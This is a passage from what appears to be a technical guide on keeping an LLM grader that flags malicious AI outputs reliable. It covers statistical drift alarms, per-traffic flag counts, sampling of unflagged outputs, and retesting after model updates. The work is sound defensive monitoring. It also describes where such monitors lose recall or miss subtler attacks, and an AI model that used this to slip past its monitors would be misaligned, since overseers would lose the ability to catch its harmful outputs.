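The size of each bet, $\lambda_i$, depends only on earlier results. $W_n$ starts at 1 and tends to grow if the grader's scores fall. A second total, with the sign reversed, tends to grow if they rise. If nothing has changed, each factor averages 1, and each total has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. If the team raises an alarm when either total reaches 40, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the team checks.

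Li's experiments concerned ratings of answers and summaries, where the average score matters, but for a malice grader a shift near the threshold matters more. The invented grader's controls could therefore include the 400 benign test outputs that scored 5 or more, the 200 malicious ones and a random sample of the rest. The team should score them all a second time and use those scores as the baseline, because outputs chosen for their high scores will tend to score a little lower next time even if the grader hasn't changed.

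#### Flag rates and score distributions

If outputs are independent, the number of flags at threshold 7 has a standard deviation of about 32 across batches of 100,000. Doubling the base rate adds only 59 flags, which is easy to miss. At threshold 9, the same change raises the count from 70 to 90, and the standard deviation is only about 8. Plotting the count at each score therefore gives an earlier warning of an attack than plotting the total number of flags.

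The team should also plot each kind of traffic separately. Suppose 2% of the stream comes from one new tool, and the FPR there triples from 1% to 3%. The total increases by about 40 flags, which looks like ordinary variation, but the count for that tool rises from about 21 to 61. Li similarly found that a test on pooled data missed a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate tests for each topic detected it.

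For agents, it also helps to track the share of tool calls that use tools missing from the test set. This requires no labels, and the team can use it as an early warning before the error rates visibly change.

#### Samples of unflagged outputs

If attackers become subtler and recall halves, the number of flags falls by only 30, which is less than one standard deviation. The share of flags that are malicious falls too, but it would also fall if attacks became rarer. To tell which has happened, the team has to keep checking for misses, both by sampling unflagged outputs from each score band and by inserting new malicious examples, as described earlier.

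#### Retesting after a change

An update to the grader can do more than make it harsher or more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models that scored machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

- All scores shift but the order stays the same. The team can move the threshold.
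- The order changes. The team has to score the outputs again with the new grader, and a malice grader would also need new measurements of recall and FPR.
- The scores bunch together until the grader can no longer separate the outputs. The team should not use the new version as it stands.

The update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 caused the last of these. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, so someone reading a few of them would have noticed nothing wrong. On a set of code reviews, the same update made the scores more lenient, but they still separated good work from bad. A team therefore can't rely on a test that used someone else's task.

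Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 calls on a varied set of examples to identify the kind of change. This is a good first check, but 200 calls are too few to confirm a low FPR, because no false alarms on 200 benign outputs would show only that the FPR is probably below 1.5%. After changing the grader or prompt, the team should rerun the whole test set and choose the threshold again.

When the graded model changes, the team needs outputs from the new model, because the grader would give the old test set the same scores as before. The team could estimate the FPR by running the new model on 3,000 ordinary tasks and reading only the flagged outputs, since so few of the others are likely to be malicious. If the FPR at threshold 7 were still 1%, there would be about 32 flagged outputs to read, which would take an hour, and the estimate would range from about 0.7% to 1.4%. Measuring recall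 takes more work, because the team has to insert failures into the new model's outputs or prompt it to misbehave.
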